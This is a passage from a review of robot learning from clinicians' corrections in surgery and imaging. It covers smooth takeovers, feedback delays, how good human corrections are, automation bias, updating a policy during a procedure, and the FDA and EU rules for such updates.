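For a value network to help determine when the clinician should step in, lack of progress would have to be a good sign of trouble. It often is when a robot is fumbling with a memory card, but a robot about to cut the wrong duct may appear to be making good progress. A surgeon may also hold an instrument still for good reasons, such as waiting for bleeding to stop. The network would need to recognise both situations, and it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Researchers can collect failures on phantoms and animal organs, but those may not resemble failures in patients.

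The recovery also has to be possible. The second agent steers towards a situation that worked before, which is reasonable for a towel that the robot can fold again but not for a torn artery. Even when a mistake is reversible, restoring only the robot's position may not fix it. Lin and colleagues show a rival method returning an arm to its demonstrated path after the gripper had closed without picking up the ring. The arm then completed the movement without the ring, just as a surgical robot might continue a stitch after dropping the needle.

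Finally, the agent would have to detect when a patient differs too much from the cases in its memory. Deng and colleagues found close matches for situations in their training runs, but acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable for failures the memory does not cover. These conditions are easiest to meet when the policy trains on a phantom. A second agent could then save a surgeon many hours of routine rescues, and a wrong rescue would damage only the phantom.

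### Passing control without a jolt

When a person takes over, their hand is rarely in the position that matches the instrument. If the software copies the hand's position directly and the two differ by 3 cm, the instrument jumps 3 cm. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), switching directly to an operator's control often made a robot hand drop its tool or release a drill's trigger. When the software applied only the movements the operator made after the takeover, the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the same remedy, so the operator's first command equals the robot hand's current pose.

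Surgeons already use a similar mechanism when they release a pedal to move their hands to a more comfortable position. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports measurements from an operation on a live pig. During 46 releases, the surgeon's right hand moved by a median of 56.5 mm and the instrument by 0.10 mm. When the surgeon took hold again, the median jump in the command was 11 micrometres. No policy was involved, but the result suggests that the problem of the position jump can be solved with surgical equipment.

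A smooth change in position can still cause a jump in force. Many robots behave like a spring when they touch something:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

Suppose the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and the robot is holding tissue taut, with the commanded position 4 mm beyond the point the gripper can reach, so that it pulls with a force of 2 newtons. If the surgeon's first command equals the gripper's actual position, the pull drops to zero and the tissue springs back. Starting from the robot's last command would preserve the pull. Huang, Ma and colleagues set the stiffness to zero during a takeover so that a person can move the arm freely. This is suitable when the robot is handling a plug, but in surgery it would release the tension on the tissue.

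Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, do start from the last command. Their software shows the operator how to match the robot hand's pose, then blends the two commands over two seconds:

command = (1 − s/2) × last robot command + (s/2) × operator's command

where s is the number of seconds since the takeover. If the robot's finger is bent by 30 degrees and the operator's by 50, the command is 35 degrees after half a second. This would suit a planned handover, but a surgeon who takes over to prevent an injury cannot wait two seconds for full control.

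Their software can also move the robot back to where it was up to five seconds before the takeover, so that the correction starts before the mistake has grown. The researchers did not use takeovers for turning a marker in the hand, because they could not restore the marker's earlier position. Cut or torn tissue would pose the same problem.

The clinician and the policy can also share control. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the robot carries out a weighted average of the person's action and the policy's throughout the correction. *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* similarly applies weights to a surgeon's commands. Sharing avoids an abrupt switch, but it can weaken an urgent correction. If the policy's action would advance the instrument 2 mm and the clinician's would withdraw it 1 mm, the instrument still advances 0.5 mm with equal weights. It withdraws only if the policy's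 weight is below one third.

Abrupt takeovers may also make poor training data. Huang, Ma and colleagues started with a policy that had a 68% success rate on a real two-pin plug, and human-gated DAgger reduced that to 36%. Their own method reached 96%. It reshapes the end of the robot's path to lead smoothly into the person's correction, and trains a separate policy to add small adjustments. Smoothing alone was probably not enough, because retraining the original policy on the smoothed paths also gave 36%.

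Researchers have paid less attention to returning control to the robot. Thompson and colleagues avoided the question by having the person finish the task, and they plan to study when people feel confident enough to hand control back. The unaided test periods in UniIntervene++ are one way to decide this on a phantom, where a failed test does little harm. In a patient, there would need to be evidence that the policy can cope before it gets the instrument back. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a review of robots that automate parts of an operation, names time as the most crucial factor in a handover but finds that studies rarely assess how well their systems hand over control.

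## Time, attention and the quality of clinicians' feedback

Even a smooth takeover comes some time after the mistake that prompted it. Suppose a policy chooses ten actions a second and moves the tip of an instrument at 5 mm a second. If the video reaches the clinician 0.2 seconds late, and the clinician needs another 0.8 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the policy takes ten more actions and the tip travels 5 mm before the correction arrives.

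If the tip were slowed to 1 mm a second, it would travel only 1 mm between the mistake and the correction, but the robot would still take ten actions in that time. The slower speed is safer, but it doesn't make the feedback easier to interpret unless the robot also makes fewer decisions per second.

### Matching feedback to an action

Suppose the clinician presses a "bad" button. If the delay were always exactly one second, the software could blame the action from one second earlier. But reaction times vary. With the range that MacGlashan and colleagues give, 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and a video delay of 0.2 seconds, the press refers to something that happened 0.4 to 1.0 seconds ago. That window contains six actions. A common remedy is to spread the feedback over the window:

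credit for an action = feedback × probability that the feedback refers to it

If every delay in the range is equally likely, a press worth −1 is split evenly among the six actions in the window, at −0.17 each. The window is wide because reaction time varies. The video delay moves the window back by two actions without widening it, so software can correct for it if the delay is known.

Five of the six actions blamed may not have been mistakes. Over many presses, the misplaced blame averages out if different actions follow the mistake each time, but not if the policy always pulls back straight after a bad push.

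Takeovers raise the same problem. RLIF treats a takeover as a penalty and gives −1 to the last action before it. In the example, the mistake came ten actions before that one. With a discount of 0.97, the critic eventually assigns the mistake a value of about −0.74, while the harmless last action keeps the full −1. RL can still learn which action was the mistake, but this takes many runs, including some without the mistake.

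A policy that copies the clinician can instead learn to link a correct movement to the wrong image. This happens if the clinician is responding to an image from a second ago and the software stores the movement with the current image.

### Measured delays

The video delay is usually small when the surgeon sits at a console in the same room, so long-distance surgery better shows how large it can get. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of prostate and kidney operations in China. Over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km, the average network round trip took 20 to 48 milliseconds. A local surgeon could take over at a second console, but none of the 32 remote operations required it.

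Those figures leave out the time needed to process and display the images. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists total delays of 31.5, 171 and 176 ms for three series of operations over 5G networks. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East in which the delay averaged 164 ms over a round trip of 28,000 km. In the example, even 176 ms is less than the time of two actions, and the tip would move 0.9 mm during the delay. The clinician's reaction time would therefore usually matter more than the network.

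Researchers disagree about how much delay a surgeon can tolerate. According to *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025), surgeons in one study found operating much harder with delays above 270 ms, and that study set 320 ms as a practical limit, but other studies found impairment at delays as short as 50 ms. Researchers may disagree partly about what counts as impairment, since people can often finish a task under delay by slowing down.

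Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, measured this with 15 engineering students. The students used a surgical console to move pegs between posts in a simulator, while software delayed their commands but not the video:

| Added delay | Average time per peg | Collisions per 90 pegs | Pegs placed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
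| Almost none | 22.1 s | About 2 | 99.6% |
| 100 ms | 27.1 s | 6 | 95.6% |
| 300 ms | 34.1 s | 14 | 92.2% |
| 500 ms | 47.9 s | 26 | 92.2% |

Half a second of delay more than doubled the time people took to do the task, and collisions rose even faster, partly because people overshot. Surgeons would probably do better than students, but soft tissue is easier to damage than pegs. If a surgeon working with a delay makes a correction by withdrawing an instrument too far and then bringing it forward again, a policy trained to copy the correction will learn both movements.

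Unpredictable interruptions were also a problem. Short, frequent losses of connection led to 67 errors, compared with 37 for longer outages, even though the longer outages blocked more of the commands overall. The students could probably wait out a long interruption, but the short ones kept surprising them.

Measurements of how long a surgeon takes to notice a policy's mistake and take over are much harder to find than measurements of network delay, so the 0.8 seconds in the opening example is an assumption. This time would also vary between people. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study outside surgery, found that novices intervened at significantly different times from intermediate and experienced operators. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, and their timing varied less. People who knew the robot's behaviour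 gave it more time to recover. A credit window fitted to novices could therefore assign an expert's feedback to the wrong actions.

### The effort of supervising

Supervising a robot can be less work than steering it. Studies often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people placed objects with a robot arm while monitoring a second task. Their average workload score was 18 when they directed the arm with their gaze and 33 when they steered it with a joystick.

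The results for surgical cameras are mixed. In a study of ten people, Colan and colleagues' camera robot cut the time for a task by about 25% and reduced workload. In the pilot study for *AutoCam* (2025), six people used an extra camera that moved by itself. Their workload ratings did not differ statistically significantly, and they tended to report more frustration than with a still camera. Six people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the frustration is plausible because a camera that moves at the wrong moment creates extra work for the user.

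Answers to these questionnaires also reflect people's expectations. In the telesurgery trial, surgeons' median workload rating was 29 for remote operations and 48 for local ones, although remote surgery is unlikely to be easier. Wang and colleagues point out that the surgeons knew which kind they were performing. The adjusted difference is also odd, because at 6.26 points it lies outside the published confidence interval of 6.41 to 31.52.

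None of these studies required people to teach the robot. A surgeon supervising a learning policy has to operate, watch the policy and judge its actions, and those judgments may be the first thing to suffer when the operation gets difficult. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons to replace human supervisors during training. Their software steers a straying robot back towards a single recorded demonstration. On five of six general tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, the robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as it did under HIL-SERL with a person correcting it.

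A person paying attention can also miss things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cites an experiment in which about 83% of 24 radiologists searching scans for lung nodules missed a large object that did not belong there. A surgeon watching for a robot's usual mistake might likewise miss an unusual one.

### How good people's corrections are

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Q-OIL* the corrections that eight people gave to a simulated robot arm. The participants were familiar with controlling robots remotely but were not surgeons. Each supervised the robot on three tasks while it learned by HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs totalled about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot for about 40,000 of them.

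To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate policy to do each task well and a critic to estimate the value of any situation or action. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. But in the steps before a takeover, the value of the situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall, so people had stepped in because progress had stalled rather than because of a single bad action.

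The set-up may have encouraged this, since the paper says participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, the finding is less surprising. Stalled progress was also a poor predictor of individual takeovers. A rule based on it found 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were actual interventions. A rule based on bad actions did worse, with 45% and 11%.

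If people do take over in response to a stall, the takeover is feedback on a whole stretch of behaviour, so it makes little sense to blame only the last action. The learning rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose gives the human's actions a bonus but keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. Otherwise, the robot would get credit for the behaviour that made someone step in.

The corrections themselves were only moderately good. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Choosing between the two at random would pick the better one half the time. The researchers also compared how long the task would take after an action with how long it would take after the best action:

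cost of an action = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations, so people seem to do worse when they take over partway through than when they control the robot from the start. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in.

These percentages may not carry over to surgery. Surgeons have years of practice and better controls than a 3D mouse, and the measure rewards only speed. A surgeon who backs away from an artery before continuing would score badly, although backing away may be what the policy should learn. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a correction is right just because a person gave it, which is also the starting point for methods that try to learn from partly right corrections.

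Experiments with simulated supervisors may not show how well a method learns from real people. When four real people supervised six learning methods, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The methods ranked differently under simulated supervisors that reacted to bad actions, but ranked the same under ones that reacted to stalled progress. RLIF's good results in simulation came from artificial experts that reacted to bad actions.

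### Reading judgements from brain signals

If giving feedback takes too much attention, software might be able to infer it from a clinician who is only watching. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) tested a first step towards this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Sixteen volunteers without surgical experience watched 1,000 clips of a robot arm pressing a rod, in place of a scalpel, onto organs in a model torso. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds. In 65% of them the robot pressed the right place hard enough, and lights on the organ went out. In the others, it missed or pressed too lightly, and at least some lights stayed on. The volunteers silently judged each action as good or bad, and the researchers trained software on each person's recordings to tell the two kinds of clip apart.

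The best version scored 67% for area under the curve, meaning that it would rank a good clip above a bad one about 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If its scores for both kinds of clip follow bell curves of the same width, it would classify about 62% of single clips correctly with a balanced threshold. Repeated readings could help, since the majority verdict of 25 independent readings, each 62% accurate, would be right about 89% of the time. Researchers could collect that many by showing recordings to a group of people after an operation, but a surgeon sees each live action only once.

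The most useful signals came 1.35 to 2.0 seconds after the start of a clip. A robot making ten actions a second would have made 13 to 20 by then. Lingelbach and colleagues accept that the delay may rule out using the signals to stop a robot, and see more promise in using them for training. In a real operation, the software would also have to work out when each action began. The researchers suggest using eye movements to detect when the person noticed something.

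The software may not have detected judgements of skill at all. The lights showed the volunteers whether the robot had succeeded, so some of the signal may be a response to the lights. A surgeon judging a cut has no such lights and may disagree with colleagues about whether the cut was good. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, and no robot learned from them.

Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* that wearable sensors can also be cumbersome for surgeons and that their data can be hard to interpret. A simpler use of the sensors is to estimate a person's mental load, which can indicate when a robot should help but not whether it helped well. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a robot took over suction whenever its software detected a high mental load. Users finished a suturing exercise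 162 seconds faster than when they controlled the suction tool themselves.

### When experts disagree

Most of the learning rules treat corrections as if they all came from one person with consistent views. Suppose a blood vessel lies straight ahead. One surgeon steers 2 mm to its left, another steers 2 mm to its right, and both are correct. A policy trained with squared error on equal numbers of these corrections learns the average, which is to go straight into the vessel.

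Surgeons can also differ in when they take over. If one takes over when an instrument comes within 3 mm of a vessel and another waits until it is within 1 mm, RLIF will penalise a distance of 2 mm about half the time. The policy then learns a compromise that neither surgeon chose. Storing the surgeon's name with each correction would let the software learn each surgeon's style separately, but from fewer corrections.

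Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a mild version of this disagreement between people and the robot. The trained policy often selected different actions from the ones people had used to correct it, probably because there was more than one good solution, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

Radiologists often disagree because their experience differs. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms on 20 brain scans. Without AI, three residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging found 69% of the aneurysms, while the two more experienced groups found 94% and 97%. However, the group with intermediate experience raised more false alarms than the residents. A system that learned from whichever radiologist was on duty would therefore receive quite different feedback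 on the same scan.

The study relied on expert opinion for its correct answers because only one of the 20 patients had undergone the more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries with contrast dye. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on every case, which makes mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

### When the software influences its own feedback

The same study tested *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Ten of the scans contained at least one place that commercial software had wrongly marked as an aneurysm. The radiologists read every scan twice, with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The table shows how often they rated the wrongly marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm:

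| Readers | Without the software | With the software's false marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant. The study had three readers in each group, too few to show that very experienced radiologists are unaffected. The software also helped inexperienced readers, raising the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

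The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong this often might lose its users' trust sooner.

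If a hospital retrained a model on radiologists' final ratings, it could reinforce the model's mistakes. At the rates in the mammogram experiment, 100 wrong suggestions would lead to about 80 wrong ratings from inexperienced readers and 54 from very experienced ones. Many of these ratings would match the model's wrong suggestions and so be treated as confirmation. Radiologists would mostly correct the implausible errors, so retraining would remove those and reinforce the plausible ones.

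More recent studies suggest that the effect varies a good deal. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in 2026, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But overall accuracy was lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. People may check a machine's work more critically when checking is explicitly their job, which would be encouraging for systems that ask clinicians for corrections.

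Clinicians can also agree with AI for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed ratings for various reasons, including findings they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Software that gives extra weight to confident feedback would then be learning partly from confidence that its own output had produced.

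Legal worries add to the problem. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a software finding even if they doubted it. If the software were trained on follow-up requests, requests made out of caution would be counted as agreement.

One way to get cleaner feedback is to have radiologists read some scans before they see the software's output, and to retrain the software only on those readings. Each would take about 43 seconds longer, judging by the aneurysm study, in which readers averaged 179 seconds per scan without the software and 136 seconds with it.

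A surgeon or sonographer who corrects a moving robot cannot make an independent judgement in this way, because they can already see what the robot is doing. It is unclear how much seeing it would sway them. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review, no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

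### Hands, feet and X-rays

Surgeons also have few ways to give feedback while operating. A surgeon who has scrubbed in cannot touch an ordinary mouse or keyboard without losing sterility, so any button near the patient needs a sterile cover. A surgeon at a robot's console does not need to stay sterile but has both hands on the handles.

The feet are often busy too. In the dVRK suturing experiments in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), users pressed pedals to disconnect the handles while they repositioned their hands, and to control the angle of the instrument. The students that Zhang and colleagues tested pressed a repositioning pedal an average of nine times while moving six pegs, or about four times a minute. The least skilled third pressed it 14 times and the most skilled third four times. Adding a pedal for "good" or "bad" feedback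 would give the feet more to do, and pressing the wrong pedal could move an instrument or record false feedback.

Speech leaves the hands and feet free, but alarms, suction and conversation can drown it out. A microphone may also pick up a "stop" that the surgeon meant for a colleague. Noise doesn't interfere with gaze. In *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse*, surgeons chose instruments by looking at them, and the robot always picked the right one, although it occasionally had to stop for recalibration. Gaze suits this task because the surgeon can look away from the operation for a moment. Feedback on a moving robot is harder to give this way, since the surgeon needs to keep watching the robot, and a long look at its instrument could mean approval, doubt or attention.

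In catheter work, watching a policy also exposes the patient to radiation, because the X-ray has to run while the instrument moves. A robot lets the operator sit behind a shield or in another room, but the patient is still exposed. Runs in the thrombectomy phantom took about twice as long with the robot as by hand, so X-ray exposure would also roughly double if the beam stayed on throughout. An experienced clinician might want to let a policy continue for a few seconds to see whether it recovers from a wrong turn, which would make the feedback more accurate but increase the patient's dose.

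## Updating a policy while a patient is being treated

A policy can learn little from one procedure, even when the feedback is accurate and well timed. The ultrasound robot that Raina and colleagues coached needed about 100,000 steps, or four hours, even with the most frequent coaching. At that rate, a ten-minute scan of a patient would supply about 4,200 steps, or 4% of that total.

### What one procedure can teach

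Some procedures provide even fewer steps. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy*, trained a robot by imitation to steer a thin camera tube through the airways of the lungs. The robot averaged 276 actions and 451 seconds per run on a phantom. Collecting 100,000 steps would take about 360 runs. The ultrasound figure may not apply to airways, but even a tenth as many steps would take about 36 runs.

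A faster computer would shorten the calculations but would not provide more experience. The network that steers the bronchoscope already chooses an action in 6 milliseconds. The robot was slower than an expert, who took 274 seconds, and Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a safety pause they built into its movements.

In HIL-SERL, robots learned most tasks in less time than many operations take, but they spent all of that time repeating a single task, and someone reset the scene after each failure. A three-hour operation may include a particular step only once, and the surgeon cannot reset the patient to try it again.

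A few corrections can still be useful if the system has very little to learn from them. A target is the easiest thing to change. If the surgeon wants a looser hold from a robot that keeps tissue taut, one correction can lower its target from 3 mm to 2 mm, because the controller can already reach any target in that range. If the target is one of the policy's inputs, the surgeon gets the looser hold for the rest of the operation without any change to the policy's parameters.

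A preference takes a few more corrections because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a robot normally holds the camera 80 mm from the tissue, and the surgeon moves it to 60, 66 and 63 mm on three occasions. The software could combine the default with the corrections:

new distance = (n × average correction + k × default) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of corrections, and k is the number of corrections the default counts as. With three corrections averaging 63 mm, a default of 80 mm and k at 2, the new distance is (3 × 63 + 2 × 80) ÷ 5, or about 70 mm. After ten corrections with the same average, it would be about 66 mm. A larger k reduces the effect of a single odd correction but makes the robot slower to adapt.

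Finally, a few corrections can train a small adjustment that the software adds to the policy's movement:

movement = policy's movement + adjustment × similarity to the corrected situation

The policy stays frozen, and an adjustment changes its output near the corrected spot. If similarity falls with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm, an adjustment of −0.4 mm has its full effect at the corrected spot, shrinks to −0.24 mm at a distance of 5 mm, and has almost no effect at 15 mm. Huang, Ma and colleagues used a similar learned adjustment for inserting plugs, but they did not train it during an attempt.

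A policy cannot learn a new skill, such as dissecting around an artery that crosses the bile duct, from a few corrections. A critic also learns little about long-term value from them, because estimating it requires the outcomes of many attempts. A few corrections also provide almost no evidence that an update has worked. If a robot places five good stitches after an update, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

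### When a fix causes new mistakes

A policy uses the same parameters in many situations, so a correction in one can change its behaviour in others. For example, a simple policy might move an instrument by a fixed fraction of its distance to the target. With a fraction of 0.2, it moves 2 mm when the target is 10 mm away. If a clinician says that 1 mm would have been better, the software can lower the fraction to 0.1. But the instrument then also moves 3 mm instead of 6 mm when the target is 30 mm away, a change the clinician didn't request.

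The side effects are harder to predict in a neural network with millions of parameters. Even a correction that changes no parameters can do harm when it is applied in the wrong place. Kwon and colleagues found this when they replayed a one-sentence correction on other attempts.

Freezing the policy and adding a small local adjustment limits this damage. Designers can also cap the adjustment, say at 0.5 mm per action, so that one bad correction cannot produce a large movement. But the cap also prevents the adjustment from fixing large errors. If the policy advances 2 mm where the clinician would withdraw 1 mm, the adjusted policy still advances at least 1.5 mm, and the clinician has to take over each time the situation recurs, as before the update.

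A cap on the size of each action gives limited protection because small movements can add up. At ten actions a second, repeated adjustments of 0.5 mm can push an instrument 5 mm off course in one second. A safe design therefore also has to limit the total displacement, or keep the instrument inside a fixed region as Empleo and colleagues proposed. A fixed region reduces flexibility, since the surgeon might have a good reason to leave it.

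### Learning too much from one patient

During an operation, part of the aim is to fit the policy closely to one patient. If this patient's tissue is unusually stiff, the robot should pull harder. The adjustment becomes a problem when it continues after the reason for it no longer applies.

The reason for a correction may disappear before the operation ends. Wu and colleagues smeared glycerol on the bronchoscope's lens and sent the bronchoscope along five routes through the phantom. It completed four, but needed an average of 419 actions, compared with 270 when the lens was clean. A clinician might well correct the policy several times during such a slow procedure. The right remedy is to clean the lens, but a policy that had already learned from the corrections might then move too boldly or in the wrong direction once the view was clear.

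Resetting the robot to its tested version after each patient prevents adjustments from carrying over to the next patient, but the surgeon then has to make the same corrections in every operation. A hospital could instead keep a profile for each surgeon, which would suit camera distance and other personal preferences. But with 20 surgeons, it would have 20 versions to check. A profile can also preserve a surgeon's bad habit that a colleague would have corrected.

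### A version nobody has tested

If the software updates its policy after each of ten corrections during an operation, the patient is treated with ten new versions of the policy that the manufacturer's test results do not cover.

Testing each new version before using it would take too long. Reasonable confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time requires about 300 successful runs in a row. At 64 seconds a run, as in the thrombectomy phantom, that would take more than five hours. A simulator could be much faster, but the thrombectomy policy did much worse in the phantom than in simulation, so success in simulation would not be reassuring.

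Another option is to run the updated policy in the background while the tested policy keeps control, and compare both with what the surgeon does. The only downside for the patient is the delay before the better version takes over. But the updated policy encounters only the situations that the tested policy gets into, so the comparison can't show how well it would recover from its own mistakes, which is the same problem DAgger was designed to address.

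It is more practical to limit what an update can change and test the whole range in advance. Suppose an update can change only one number, and engineers test nine settings of it with 300 runs each. The work grows quickly if they allow more numbers to change and test every combination:

| Numbers an update can change | Combinations | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 81 | 24,300 |
| 3 | 729 | 218,700 |

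A laboratory could manage the first row on a phantom. The third row would need a simulator or a justification for skipping most combinations. A neural network has far too many parameters for this approach, which is a strong reason for updates made during a procedure to change a target or a preference and leave the network unchanged.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong, is a useful addition because keeping the old version takes little storage. But someone or something has to notice the problem first, perhaps from two takeovers soon after an update, and by then the new version has already acted. Rollback also discards any improvements from the update, and if the two versions would move the instrument differently at that moment, switching can jolt it just as a clumsy takeover can.

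### The American rules

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would rule out most learning during use if manufacturers could not get permission in advance. They can do so through an optional predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025).

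Under the FDA's earlier final version (2024), a plan should have three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second gives the protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with pass marks fixed beforehand, and how the update reaches users. The third weighs benefits and risks, including how the changes interact.

In FDA's webinar on the guidance (2025), officials described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Under its plan, the manufacturer had permission to make detection faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. Retraining made the system 20% faster and kept both measures above those levels, so the manufacturer did not need a new application. It did need one for a version used with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not include that change.

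Updating the policy between procedures fits this scheme well. A manufacturer could collect a month of takeovers, retrain the policy, test it on separate data, and release it if it passed. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A hospital that retrained its robot on its surgeons' corrections and tested it on its own patients would therefore not meet this advice.

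The guidance could also allow an update during a procedure, though it does not discuss one directly. The FDA says that it will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, that devices may adapt to a clinical site or an individual patient, and that updates may range from yearly to continuous. When someone asked at the webinar whether the guidance covered devices that keep learning, Nicholas Petrick of the FDA said that in general it did.

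Every change in a plan has to be specific and testable, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of them. For automatic updates, it suggests "guardrails" on how far they can go. Moving a camera-distance setting between 55 and 85 mm could plausibly meet these conditions. Retraining a whole network on whatever the surgeon corrects probably could not, because no one can specify the result beforehand. The officials also urged companies planning automatic or local changes to talk to the agency early, which suggests that it has no standard answer.

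If retraining fails or a new version misses its pass mark, the FDA treats that as a deviation from the update plan, which can make the device illegal to sell and lead to seizure or an injunction. A robot that updated itself during an operation would therefore have to run its own acceptance test and reject a failed update without waiting for an engineer.

The agency also recommends that manufacturers tell users what has changed, how the device now performs and what data went into the update. This is easy to do for a quarterly release, but if the policy were updated during an operation, the surgeon would have to take in this information while operating, or the robot would behave differently without explanation.

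In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on applications to market robotic surgical devices, as Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It covers systems under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, reports that the draft excludes autonomous robots, robots operated from another room, and interventional catheters, although the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to the first two. Most of the policies that surgeons might correct, including every guidewire policy, therefore fall outside its scope.

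The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices on 2 and 3 December 2026. The notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), says the aim was to deepen the agency's understanding of these devices, so binding rules are probably not coming soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency hopes to finalise two pieces of guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, one on surgical robots and one, in draft since January 2025, on managing AI devices over their whole life.

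A policy can also change without any correction from a clinician. Some surgical robots and report-drafting tools build on a general model from another company, which may update it at any time. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for controlling changes, which range from keeping internal records to getting the agency's authorisation first. A supplier's update could change how a robot that takes spoken corrections interprets "a bit to the left", even if every surgeon has used the phrase consistently.

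### The European rules

The European Union regulates these systems under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, governs the device as a whole. Devices with more than minimal risk need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks them, and the manufacturer must submit any significant planned change to that body for review. As adopted, the regulation has no equivalent of the American change control plan. A policy can be updated between procedures with the right approval, but a significant update during a procedure is hard to reconcile with a review that takes weeks or months.

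The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. It covers learning during use more directly than the older law does. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Much like the American approach, the Act favours updates within known limits. It treats updates made during a procedure the same way as updates made after one.

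The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, where biased outputs influence later inputs. A segmentation tool that retrains on its own outlines after radiologists accept them too readily would be an example. One way to meet this duty is to have radiologists read some scans without the software.

The Act's rules on human oversight require that the person in charge be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state. Designers must also account for people's tendency to rely too much on its output. The red button in the thrombectomy experiment largely meets the stopping requirement for a guidewire, but an arm holding tissue would also have to keep its grip. Being able to stop a robot does not help much if the clinician cannot tell that an update has just changed its behaviour.

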